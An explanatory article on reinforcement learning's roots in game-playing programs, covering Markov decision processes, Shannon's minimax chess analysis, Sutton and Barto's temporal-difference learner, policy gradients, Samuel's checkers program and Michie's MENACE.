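# Reinforcement learning from games: states, actions, rational opponents and the maximisation of reward

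## States, actions, rewards and the assumption of a rational opponent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward, a number it receives after acting. Nobody tells the program which action would have been right, unlike in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. Researchers have taught robots to walk this way by rewarding them in proportion to their forward motion at each step. Since 2022 AI companies have also used reinforcement learning at scale to train large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*.

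Many of the ideas come from board games. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) explained that chess is a good place to start because its rules sharply define the allowed moves and the goal, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. A board game also has another player with a stake in the result, which a walking robot does not have to deal with. Any program that plays must assume something about what that player will do, and the traditional assumption is that the player will do whatever is best for itself.

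### The terms on a small board

Noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, is small enough to illustrate the terms state, action and reward. Two players take turns marking a square on a three-by-three board, and the first to get three marks in a row wins.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for what can happen next. In noughts and crosses, it consists of the contents of each square and whose turn it is, which one can work out by counting the marks. Each square can hold a cross, a nought or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, not all of which can arise in a legal game. An *action* is a choice open to the player in a state, in this case a legal move. A *policy* is the player's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may assign probabilities to the actions. For example, a simple but weak policy is to take the centre if it is free and otherwise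 pick an empty square at random.

The *reward* is the number the learner receives after acting: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and 0 after every move that leaves the game unfinished. The *value* of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from that state onward, given how the players will act. If a board has two crosses in a row, the third square of the row is empty, and it is cross's turn, no reward has arrived yet, but the value is already +1 for a competent cross player. It is lower for a player who marks squares at random and so may miss the win. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, base the choice of action on value, so a good player moves towards states of high value even when the immediate reward is small or zero.

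Noughts and crosses is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A *rational opponent* chooses what is best for itself, which in a zero-sum game is also what is worst for the learner. A programmer who assumes a rational opponent in such a game therefore doesn't need a separate theory of what the opponent wants.

### The Markov decision process

The mathematics of reinforcement learning starts from a model with only one player. Its name is the *Markov decision process*. The player is the *agent*, and everything outside the agent is the *environment*. At step $t$ the agent is in state $S_t$ and takes action $A_t$. The environment responds with a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$, according to fixed probabilities:

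$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\; R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\; A_t=a\}.$$

The probability is conditioned only on the present state and action. This is the Markov property, which means that once the present state is known, how the agent reached it makes no further difference. Sutton and Barto treat the property as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

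In chess, the state must include more than the arrangement of the pieces. Shannon defined a position to include the pieces, the side to move, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which determines who may still castle), the last move (which determines whether a pawn may capture *en passant*) and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (because of the fifty-move drawing rule). For simplicity, he ignored the rule that a position occurring three times is a draw. Including it would require adding a record of earlier positions to the state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) also distinguishes the state from what the agent observes. The two are the same in chess and in noughts and crosses, where both players see everything, but not in a card game with hidden hands.

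The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. From step $t$ onward the rewards add up to the *return*,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the next reward counts in full, the one after it at 0.9 and the one after that at 0.81. For games that always end, one can set $\gamma = 1$ and simply add the rewards. In noughts and crosses all of them except the last are zero, so the return is the result of the game, whichever move one counts from.

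The value of a state under a policy is the expected return, $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. The goal of the agent, as Murphy states it, is to find the policy with the highest value at the starting state:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi v_\pi(s_0).$$

"Expected" here means an average over everything that chance decides, including the agent's own random choices. This average does not account for risk. A guaranteed draw and an even gamble between a win and a loss are both worth 0, so an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer one to the other.

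The model so far includes only one decision-maker. To represent a two-player game, we have to fix the opponent's policy and treat the opponent as part of the environment. The learner marks a square, the opponent marks another, and the learner faces a new board $s'$. The probability of reaching $s'$ is the probability that this opponent makes the move that produces it. This works as long as the opponent's policy stays the same and depends only on the board. If the opponent remembers earlier games and adapts to them, $p$ is not fixed and the model no longer describes the game correctly.

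### Minimax

A program that does not know its opponent's policy can use *minimax*, a rule from game theory, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome, after the opponent's best reply, is the least bad.

The calculation runs over a game tree, in which nodes stand for states and edges for moves, as lecture slides from the University of Bonn define it. Shannon took from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games the result that every position in chess, which has no dice and no hidden information, is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if both sides play correctly. In principle, one can find out which by working backward from the ends of all possible games. A computer can do this for noughts and crosses, but Shannon showed that it is not feasible for chess. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities,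 and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and then estimating how good the resulting position is. The estimate, a function $f(P)$ of the position $P$, is one side's score minus the other's. Each side scores 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It loses half a point for each weak pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The king is worth 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. In reinforcement learning terms, $f$ is a hand-made estimate of the value of a state, not a reward, because having a queen does not in itself win the game.

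In Shannon's worked example White has three moves to choose from, and Black has three replies to each. That gives nine positions, and $f$ assigns each of them a number. Black wants the number to be low. If White plays the first move, Black's best reply leads to a position worth +1. After the second move Black can reach −7, and after the third −6. White therefore plays the first move. In symbols, if $M_i$ is a move by White and $M_{ij}$ a reply by Black, White chooses $i$ to attain

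$$\max_i \; \min_j \; f(M_{ij} M_i P).$$

Looking two moves ahead for each side requires another max and min inside the first pair. Black's other replies to the second move may be very good for White, but they do not affect the choice because the calculation assumes that Black will not play them.

Shannon knew how strange this assumed opponent is. The "unlimited intellect assumed in the theory of games" makes no mistakes, and for such a player the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. Shannon imagined a game between two such players, Mr. A and Mr. B. They sit down, draw for colours and look at the pieces for a moment. Then, before either has moved a piece, one of them resigns or they agree to a draw.

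An exact evaluation of chess would have only three possible values, for a win, a draw and a loss. Shannon's $f$ has a whole range of values, which he defended because in practice a game is easy to win with an extra queen but may be very hard to win with an extra pawn. That difference exists only for players who can make mistakes. So $f$ allows for human fallibility, but the step that takes the minimum does not. It assumes that Black always finds the reply that is worst for White, as judged by White's own formula and within White's own search horizon.

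In return for the assumption, minimax gives a guarantee. Stanford CS221's *Games*, a set of lecture slides from a university course in artificial intelligence, puts it as an inequality. Write $V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the expected result when the agent follows $\pi_1$ and the opponent $\pi_2$. Then

$$V(\pi_{\max}, \pi_{\min}) \le V(\pi_{\max}, \pi_{\text{opp}}) \quad \text{for every opponent policy } \pi_{\text{opp}}.$$

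An agent with a minimax value of 1 gets at least 1 against any opponent, and may get more if the opponent blunders. Proving this requires searching to the end of the game. A program that stops early and relies on an estimate, as Shannon's does, has a guarantee only as good as the estimate.

### When the opponent makes mistakes

A guaranteed minimum can be lower than the best available result. The Stanford slides illustrate this with a game of three bins. The agent picks a bin, and the opponent then picks one of the two numbers in it as the agent's payoff.

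| Bin | Numbers | Against an opponent who minimises | Against an opponent who picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50, 50 | −50 | 0 |
| B | 1, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −5, 15 | −5 | 5 |

Minimax chooses bin B. Against a random opponent, B brings 2 on average, which is more than the guaranteed 1, as the inequality requires. But bin C would bring 5 on average, so an agent that knew its opponent was random and still chose B would lose more than half of the average reward it could get. If the agent chose C because it wrongly believed the opponent was random, it would get −5.

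Usually one knows something in between. Suppose the learner has two moves. Move A gives a 0.5 chance of winning whatever the opponent replies. Move B gives a 0.2 chance after the best reply and a certain win after a mistake. Minimax compares 0.5 with 0.2 and picks A. Now let the opponent make the mistake with probability $e$. The chance of winning with B is

$$0.2\,(1-e) + 1.0\,e = 0.2 + 0.8e,$$

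which is greater than 0.5 as soon as $e$ is greater than 0.375. Against an opponent who errs half the time, B wins 60 per cent of games and A still wins 50. The learner does not have to know $e$ exactly. It has to know on which side of 37.5 per cent it lies, and a wrong guess is costly in both directions: B against a flawless opponent gives up 0.3 of a win per game, and A against one who always errs gives up 0.5.

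The blog *Probably wrong* reports something similar in real noughts and crosses, where a minimax player never loses and always draws against a copy of itself, much as Mr. A and Mr. B might. When it moves second against an opponent who marks squares at random, it still draws about a fifth of the games. Some of those draws are probably unavoidable, since even a random player sometimes blocks the right square. But plain minimax also can't favour a move that leaves the opponent five ways to go wrong over a move that leaves just one, because the game is a draw with correct play and every safe move therefore has the same minimax value, 0.

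### Sutton and Barto's noughts-and-crosses learner

Shannon thought the chief weakness of the proposed chess machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. An opponent who had beaten it once could win again by repeating the same moves, so Shannon suggested that the machine choose randomly between moves of nearly equal value. He also mentioned that a second program could adjust the numbers in $f$ according to the results of games, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program later did something similar.

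Sutton and Barto open their textbook with a learner for noughts and crosses that does not use minimax, because minimax "assumes a particular way of playing by the opponent". They point out that a minimax player would never enter a position from which it could lose, even if it always won from there because the opponent played badly. Another classical technique, dynamic programming, can compute the best policy against any given opponent, but it needs the probability of each move the opponent might make on every board. Since nobody has those probabilities, their learner has to find the opponent's weaknesses by playing.

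The learner keeps a table with one number for each board, its current estimate of the probability of winning from there. It plays crosses, so boards with three crosses in a row get 1. Boards with three noughts in a row and full boards without a winner get 0. Every other board starts at 0.5. On its turn, the learner looks up the boards that its possible moves would produce and usually moves to the one with the highest number. Occasionally it picks one of the other moves at random. These exploratory moves take it to boards it would otherwise never see. Without them, an unlucky early result could make it avoid a good move permanently.

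Counting a draw as no better than a loss changes how the learner plays. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw, and another wins one game in ten and loses the other nine. If a win earns +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the second move is worth −0.8, so the learner should take the draw. In Sutton and Barto's table, a win is worth 1 and a draw or a loss 0, so the second move is worth 0.1 and the learner chooses it over the draw.

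Learning happens during play. After each move that was not exploratory, the program shifts the number of the earlier board $S$ a fraction of the way toward the number of the later board $S'$:

$$V(S) \leftarrow V(S) + \alpha\,[\,V(S') - V(S)\,].$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is the *step size*. Let it be 0.1, and let the learner pass through board $X$, then board $Y$, and then win. When it goes from $X$ to $Y$, both stand at 0.5, so nothing changes. When it goes from $Y$ to the win, $Y$ moves a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 1:

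$$V(Y) = 0.5 + 0.1\,(1 - 0.5) = 0.55.$$

The next time the learner goes from $X$ to $Y$, it finds the improved number there, and

$$V(X) = 0.5 + 0.1\,(0.55 - 0.5) = 0.505.$$

The effect of the win spreads backward, at first by one board per game, until it reaches the opening. The value of $Y$ rises to 0.595 if it leads to a second win and falls to 0.495 if it leads to a loss.

This is the simplest case of *temporal-difference learning*, so called because the correction depends on the difference between two estimates made at successive times. The general rule also allows for rewards along the way and for discounting:

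$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,].$$

The noughts-and-crosses table does not list the reward separately, because the finished boards already hold the 1 or the 0. Sutton and Barto compare the rule to a driver who expects to be home in 30 minutes, is stuck in a jam after 25, and now thinks the rest will take another 25. The driver can start raising the original estimate toward 50 at once, without waiting to get home.

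The program stores no description of the opponent, but the opponent's replies help determine which board comes next, so its habits affect the numbers in the table. In the earlier example of moves A and B, the learner never estimates $e$, but the number for the board after B still drifts toward $0.2 + 0.8e$, and the learner comes to choose B if the opponent errs often enough to make it the better move. Sutton and Barto note that, for any fixed opponent and a step size that shrinks in the right way, the table converges to the true probabilities of winning under the learner's best play. The program then plays optimally against that opponent, except when it makes exploratory moves. It even sets traps several moves deep for a short-sighted opponent, without modelling the opponent or searching ahead through sequences of moves.

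That result assumes a fixed opponent. Suppose the opponent has been making the mistake 60 per cent of the time, so that the learner values the board after B at 0.68, and then stops making it altogether. If the table already holds the correct value of 0.2 for the board after the best reply, each further game moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 0.2, giving 0.632, 0.589, 0.550, 0.515 and 0.483. The learner plays B five more times before it returns to A, with a 0.2 chance of winning each game instead of 0.5. That is tolerable if the step size is constant and the opponent rarely changes. If the step size had shrunk almost to zero, as the convergence result requires, the learner would go on playing B for a very long time. Minimax would lose nothing when the opponent changed, because it never relied on the mistake.

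Sutton and Barto ask, as an exercise for the reader, what happens if the learner plays against itself, with both sides learning. This is *self-play*, training in which a program's opponent is itself or an earlier version of itself. The convergence result does not carry over directly, because each side is part of the other's environment and neither stays fixed. Self-play is still worth trying because a policy that exploits a particular mistake stops working once the other side learns to avoid it. This pushes a program toward moves that hold up against good replies, without anyone having to build a rational opponent into the program.

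### The policy gradient

A learner can also adjust its policy directly, without a table of values. Donald Michie described such a machine for noughts and crosses, called MENACE, in the early 1960s, and Sutton and Barto include it in their history of the field. MENACE had a matchbox for each position, filled with beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the matching box. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used, or removed some, depending on the result. The proportions of the colours in a box are the probabilities of the moves, so the beads are a policy.

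A *policy gradient* method does the same with calculus. The policy $\pi_\theta$ now depends on a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, which may be the connection weights of a neural network, and $J(\theta)$ is the expected return when the agent follows it. The gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises the expected return fastest, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(S_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\right].$$

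The factor $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$ gives the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the chosen action more likely. The factor in front of it sets the size and sign of the step. $G_t$ is the actual result, and $b(S_t)$ is the *baseline*, usually an estimate of the expected result from that state. The difference $G_t - b(S_t)$ is the *advantage*. The update makes a move more likely if the game then went better than expected, and less likely if it went worse. Yang and colleagues write the advantage as $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, where $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ and $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from the state. The result of a single game is a noisy sample of $Q_\pi$.

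Suppose a learner chooses between two moves with probability 0.5 each, scores 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and expects 0.6 from the position. The usual exponential formula computes the probabilities from one preference number per move, and the step size is 0.1. If the learner picks the left-hand move and wins, the advantage is 0.4 and the probability of that move rises to about 0.51. If it loses instead, the advantage is −0.6 and the probability falls to about 0.485. Because one game changes the probabilities so little, the method needs a great many games.

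The formula stays correct with any baseline that does not depend on the action, or with none. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so the baseline's effects on them cancel out on average. The baseline does, however, affect the amount of noise. Suppose a learner wins nine games in ten against a weak opponent. Without a baseline, every win counts as 1 and reinforces whatever moves the learner made, good or bad, while a loss counts as 0 and has no effect. With a baseline of 0.9, a win counts as only 0.1 and a loss as −0.9. In a test on a small simulated corridor, averaged over 100 runs, Sutton and Barto's program learned much faster with a baseline than without one.

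The baseline is the expected result, so it also depends on the opponent's strength. With rewards of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, a learner that expects 0.8 against a beginner gets an advantage of −0.8 from a draw, and the moves that led to it become less likely. Against an expert, the learner may expect −0.5, and the same draw then has an advantage of +0.5.

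## Samuel's checkers program and where reward maximisation came from

Shannon had suggested that a second program could adjust the numbers in an evaluation function. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, first tried this on checkers (draughts in Britain). He had a program playing checkers in 1952 and one that learned in 1955, and he showed the learning program on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) gives the full account. Samuel preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules left more room to study the learning. Even so, checkers is far too large to search to the end. Samuel estimated that a complete exploration would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves.

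Each side starts with twelve men, which move diagonally forward and capture by jumping over an enemy piece. A man that reaches the far row becomes a king and may also move backward. A player who has no legal move loses, usually because no pieces are left. The state is the arrangement of men and kings, together with whose turn it is, and an action is a legal move, but what served as the reward is harder to identify.

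### How the program chose a move

Samuel's *scoring polynomial*, like Shannon's $f$, is a hand-made estimate of how good a position is. It adds up several terms, each multiplied by a coefficient that sets its importance:

$$\text{score}(P) = c_0 x_0(P) + c_1 x_1(P) + \cdots + c_n x_n(P).$$

The term $x_0$ measures piece advantage, counting a king as 3 and a man as 2. Other terms measure mobility (how many squares a side can move to), control of the centre, and whether a side still guards its back row, where enemy men would become kings. Each term is one side's score minus the other's.

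The program looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's move separately. If a capture was pending, it looked further, up to a limit of 20, to avoid scoring a position in the middle of an exchange. It then scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backward by minimax to choose its next move. Samuel pointed out that the program could not simply head for the position with the highest score, because reaching it would require the opponent's cooperation.

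Samuel also reduced the magnitude of each score slightly with every step back up the tree. Without this, a program with two kings against one could score all its moves as equally good because they all still led to a win, and keep moving without ever winning. With the reduction, quicker wins and slower losses score higher. Sutton and Barto compare the technique to discounting, since the factor $\gamma$ in the return also makes a win worth less the longer it takes.

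### An opponent with the same faults

In a sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel wrote that the program chose its move "on the assumption that the opponent would also apply the same selection rules". Like Shannon's, this imagined opponent picks the reply that looks best according to the program's own polynomial and within its search horizon. The opponent is therefore rational only by the program's flawed standard, and it ignores anything the polynomial leaves out.

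Suppose the program is considering a move that allows two replies. The polynomial scores the position at +2 after reply X and +5 after reply Y, so the program values its move at +2, the lower of the two scores. But Y gives up a piece for an attack that wins long after the search has stopped. A master plays Y, which the program had scored as the weaker reply. Checkers players call such sacrifices pitches, and Samuel had trouble with them whichever side made them. A search that stops before the attack succeeds counts only the lost piece, and he found no practical way to make the program search far enough in every case.

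The 1967 program also used *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips parts of the tree. Once the search finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it skips the remaining replies to that move. The program chooses the same move as full minimax with much less computation. The effective number of branches at each position fell from about 6 to 2.6. Some of the skipped lines involve blunders by the opponent, which minimax ignores anyway.

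Samuel knew that his program could not exploit weaknesses a human opponent had revealed earlier in the game, but he thought such tactics had "little place in games of complete information". An anonymous reviewer disagreed, arguing that a good player sets a distant objective and wins because the opponent does not notice it in time. Samuel printed the objection in a footnote and added in its support that the masters who had beaten the program had all asked searching questions about how it worked, whereas good players who failed to win were usually in awe of it and did not try to understand it.

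### Rote learning

In *rote learning*, the simplest way to learn from experience, the program saved each position it met in play with the score its search had produced. When a later search ended at a saved position, the program used the stored score. If every search went three moves deep, the stored score already accounted for three further moves, so the new search in effect looked six moves ahead. The program then saved the new result, and later searches could build on it.

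The program played against itself and many human opponents, played through published games, and accumulated about 53,000 positions on tape. It discarded positions it had not used for a long time. It learned to play the opening very well and to recognise most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but it hardly improved in the middle of the game. Samuel estimated that a significant improvement there would take at least 20 times as many positions. He rated the program a better-than-average novice but definitely not an expert.

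### Learning by generalisation

A stored position helps only if it comes up again, whereas a better coefficient can help in any position. Samuel's second method, *learning by generalisation*, therefore adjusted the polynomial itself. To tell whether a change was an improvement, the program needed a measure of its performance, but its only measure was the polynomial it was adjusting. Samuel got around this by relying on the search. The further ahead a program looks, the less its crude scoring matters, so a score found by looking ahead can serve as a standard for a score read directly off the board.

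The program saved the score of its position on each turn. After it had moved and the opponent had replied, it searched from the new position and computed

$$\delta = (\text{backed-up score of the new position}) - (\text{saved score of the earlier position}).$$

If the saved score was +6 and the search now gives +10, then $\delta$ is +4. The earlier score was apparently too low, so the terms that had raised it should get more weight and the terms that had lowered it should get less. If $\delta$ is negative, the weights should change in the opposite direction. This is close to the temporal-difference update, with $\delta$ in place of $V(S') - V(S)$ and a search added at the later position. Sutton and Barto credit Samuel as the first to propose and implement a learning method that included the temporal-difference idea.

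The program calculated the coefficients more indirectly than this. For each term, it kept a running record of how well the term's sign agreed with the sign of $\delta$, and it set the coefficients according to these correlations. It used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38. When a term repeatedly had the weakest correlation, the program moved it to the back of a reserve list and replaced it with another.

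At first Samuel had little success getting the program to generalise while it played both sides. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its polynomial after every move, while Beta kept the same polynomial for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received Alpha's polynomial. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero, a drastic change meant to move it away from a bad polynomial. This is an early form of self-play.

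In this arrangement, the assumption that the opponent chose moves by the same rules as Alpha was nearly true, because Beta's polynomial was an earlier version of Alpha's. Alpha could therefore improve against Beta without exposing a weakness that they shared.

Bad play by the opponent caused a different problem. When the opponent blundered, the next score jumped and $\delta$ was positive. The program then gave more weight to whichever terms had favoured the earlier position, although that position may have been no better than its score. Samuel found that this frequently led to wrong adjustments, so he made the corrections smaller when $\delta$ was positive than when it was negative. If the opponent always plays as the program predicts, a positive $\delta$ can only mean that the earlier score was too low. The smaller corrections partly allowed for the possibility that the opponent had made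 a mistake.

### The results

Samuel reported that 8 to 10 hours of playing time were enough for the program to learn to play better than the person who had written it. That was a modest standard, since he described himself in 1967 as "not a very good checker player". In the first test of learning by generalisation, Alpha played 28 games against Beta:

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Samuel's account of the play |
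|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | Steadily improving, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | Approaching a better-than-average player |

Alpha lost most of the last seven games even though the program was playing its best checkers so far. Beta had been adopting Alpha's improvements, so the score between them showed only which copy was ahead, not how strong either was.

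The learning in this series was erratic. In a second series, with smaller corrections for positive $\delta$ and several other changes, Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned against comparing the totals directly, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's polynomial during some of the games. The program now played a good middle game, but its openings were weak, and after 28 games it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

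The program also stopped improving fairly soon. Samuel attributed the plateau to the list of terms, which people had written and the program could not extend. By 1967 he had replaced the polynomial with *signature tables*, which store a value for each combination of several features instead of adding their effects. He trained them by *book learning*, in which the program went through positions from master games and adjusted its evaluation to favour the master's move. On a scale where 1 means the program always rates the master's move above every alternative, the tables reached 0.48 after about 175,000 moves, while the polynomial levelled off at 0.26. Book learning is supervised learning because it treats the master's move as the correct answer, so these gains did not come from winning games.

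In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel wrote that his hopes for the tables "were never realized". Even players below master strength had found the program's limitations and could lead it into positions it played very badly. He described the program's improvement from adjusting its weights as "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the procedure had any essential merit.

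The program nevertheless became famous, largely because it won a single game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later developed the much stronger checkers program Chinook, analysed the game in a book that the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes at length. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and did not play in the major tournaments. According to Chinook, the game was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, which moved the last man off his back row and gave the program a free king. The program later made a blunder that would have allowed Nealey to draw, but he did not see the chance. Samuel's notes praised the blunder as a masterstroke. In a rematch by mail the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five.

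Stronger players beat the program easily. Samuel recorded that Walter Hellman, the world champion, won all four games of a 1965 match played by mail and drew one hurried game in person. Schaeffer instead reports that in 1966 the program lost four games to Hellman and four to the challenger, Derek Oldbury. By either account, the program was well below championship level. Yet the Nealey game left the impression that computers had solved checkers, and according to the University of Alberta, researchers largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years.

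### No reward for winning

Sutton and Barto's noughts-and-crosses learner assigns a value of 1 to every board it has won, and this value spreads back to earlier boards. Samuel's learning rule had no such fixed value for a win. Instead, he fixed the coefficient of the piece advantage and let the program adjust the rest. If the sign of that coefficient were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would make it better at that game. Samuel therefore regarded the term as "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". Sutton and Barto observe that the program's actual goal was to improve its piece advantage, which in checkers is highly correlated with winning.

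This scheme has a weakness, because $\delta$ measures only whether two scores agree. If the polynomial gave every position a score of 0, looking ahead would also give 0. $\delta$ would then always be 0, and the program would make no corrections even though its scores were useless for choosing a move. The noughts-and-crosses table cannot settle into this state, because the finished boards hold fixed values. If every other entry were 0, those entries would conflict with the winning board's value of 1 as soon as the learner won a game.

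Samuel noted that the program might keep only terms that have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board, but he believed that the compulsory piece-advantage term prevented this. Sutton and Barto reply that the fixed term only makes the problem less likely, because the adjustable terms could cancel it. They are right that this could happen, though exact cancellation would take some coincidence and partial cancellation is easier to imagine. A side with more pieces usually has more squares to move to, so a negative coefficient on mobility would offset some of the value given to extra pieces.

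A program like this can get worse with experience even as its scores become more consistent with one another. According to Sutton and Barto, Samuel saw his program get worse during long runs of self-play. He thought it was stuck at a local peak, a set of coefficients that no small change could improve, and that setting the largest coefficient to zero freed it. Sutton and Barto suggest that it may instead have drifted to a set of coefficients that was consistent but had little to do with winning. Setting the largest coefficient to zero would help in either case, so its success does not show which explanation is correct.

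Winning helped decide whether Beta adopted Alpha's polynomial, and a $\delta$ large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss had four times the usual effect on the correlations. But a match result can only favour one whole polynomial over another, without identifying which positions or terms were responsible.

### Whether reward maximisation came from games

Samuel's checkers program, the best-known early game-learning program, did not maximise a reward for winning, which counts against the idea that reward maximisation began with board games. Sutton and Barto trace reinforcement learning to three lines of work that came together in the late 1980s: the study of trial-and-error learning in animals, optimal control, and temporal-difference methods.

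The idea that reward changes behaviour is older than computers. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the *law of effect*, which says that an animal's response to a situation becomes more likely to recur in that situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Stronger satisfaction or discomfort has a stronger effect. Thorndike's situation, response and satisfaction correspond closely to state, action and reward. But the law includes no opponent and no total to maximise, since it describes how behaviour changes without defining which behaviour would be best. Alan Turing applied the idea to machines in a 1948 report. He described a design in which a "pain" signal cancels the machine's tentative choices and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent.

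Donald Michie's matchbox machine MENACE applied the same principle to a game. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) wrote that his picture of learning used "the concepts and terminology of the experimental psychologist". The machine had 287 boxes, one for each position the opening player could meet, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. The first box held four beads for each of three openings: corner, edge and centre. After a win, the operator added three beads of the chosen colour to every box used in the game. After a draw, the operator added one bead, and after a loss, the operator removed the bead that had been picked.

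Each opening therefore began with a probability of 4/12, or 33 per cent. One win raised the probability of the opening used to 7/15, or 47 per cent, and one loss lowered it to 3/11, or 27 per cent. Boxes for later moves held fewer beads of each colour, so a single result changed their probabilities more. The box for the machine's last real choice held only one bead per move, so a loss removed that move altogether. Michie wanted the probabilities of late moves to change fastest because those moves were more likely to be responsible for the result.

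MENACE made no assumption about how its opponent would play, but its learning still depended on the opponent. Michie simulated the machine on a computer and found that learning against random play was much harder than learning against an expert, because an expert's replies lead to only a small part of the game tree. Neither of two runs against a random opponent reached faultless play. When both sides learned, they played at a near-expert level after a few hundred games.

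Michie then decided to judge each result against the average of past results. He thought it obvious that a draw should count as a success for a player who usually loses and as a failure for one who usually wins. With a win worth $V = 1$, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and with $\mu$ as the running average, the program multiplied the odds of each move it had made by

$$M^{\,V-\mu},$$

where $M$ is a number above 1 that is larger for moves near the end of the game. The exponent is the advantage of the later policy gradient methods. Take $M = 2$ and a move that the program chooses half the time. A draw lowers its probability to about 36 per cent if $\mu$ is 0.8, and raises it to about 59 per cent if $\mu$ is −0.5.

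Neither Thorndike nor Michie had a theory of the best possible behaviour over time. That came from optimal control, the study of how to steer a system so as to minimise a cost or maximise a return. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. In the notation of Markov decision processes, which Bellman introduced in 1957, the best achievable value satisfies

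$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\big].$$

Like Bellman's equation, minimax works backward from later states to earlier ones. But it takes the minimum over the opponent's replies instead of averaging over chance outcomes, and it has no rewards to add up along the way. Sutton and Barto consider it possible that Shannon's chess paper influenced Bellman, but they know of no evidence that it did.

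The strongest case that reward maximisation owes a debt to games rests on game theory, which is distinct from programs that play board games. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) contains an argument for maximising an *expected* number. Suppose a person can compare any two gambles, and their preferences do not run in circles. Suppose also that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one does not reverse the choice between them. Then one can assign each outcome a number, called its *utility*, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

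Suppose a chess player is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble that wins with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses. If a win has utility 1 and a loss 0, the draw must have utility 0.7. Scoring a win, a draw and a loss as +1, 0 and −1 describes a different player, who is indifferent when the gamble wins half the time. Although the theorem comes from a book on games, it applies even without an opponent. Utility summarises preferences that a person already has, whereas in reinforcement learning the designer chooses the rewards first and the program's behaviour follows from them.

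Samuel's clearest claim to priority is in temporal-difference learning, but even there the later field did not grow directly out of his program. He seems to have taken his inspiration from Shannon and did not refer to animal learning. Sutton and Barto reached the idea in the late 1970s through theories of animal learning and the work of Harry Klopf, who thought researchers had neglected the drive to obtain something from the environment. They recognised the connection with Samuel "only afterward". Christopher Watkins fully combined temporal-difference learning with optimal control in 1989, and the success of the backgammon program TD-Gammon in 1992 drew more attention to the field.

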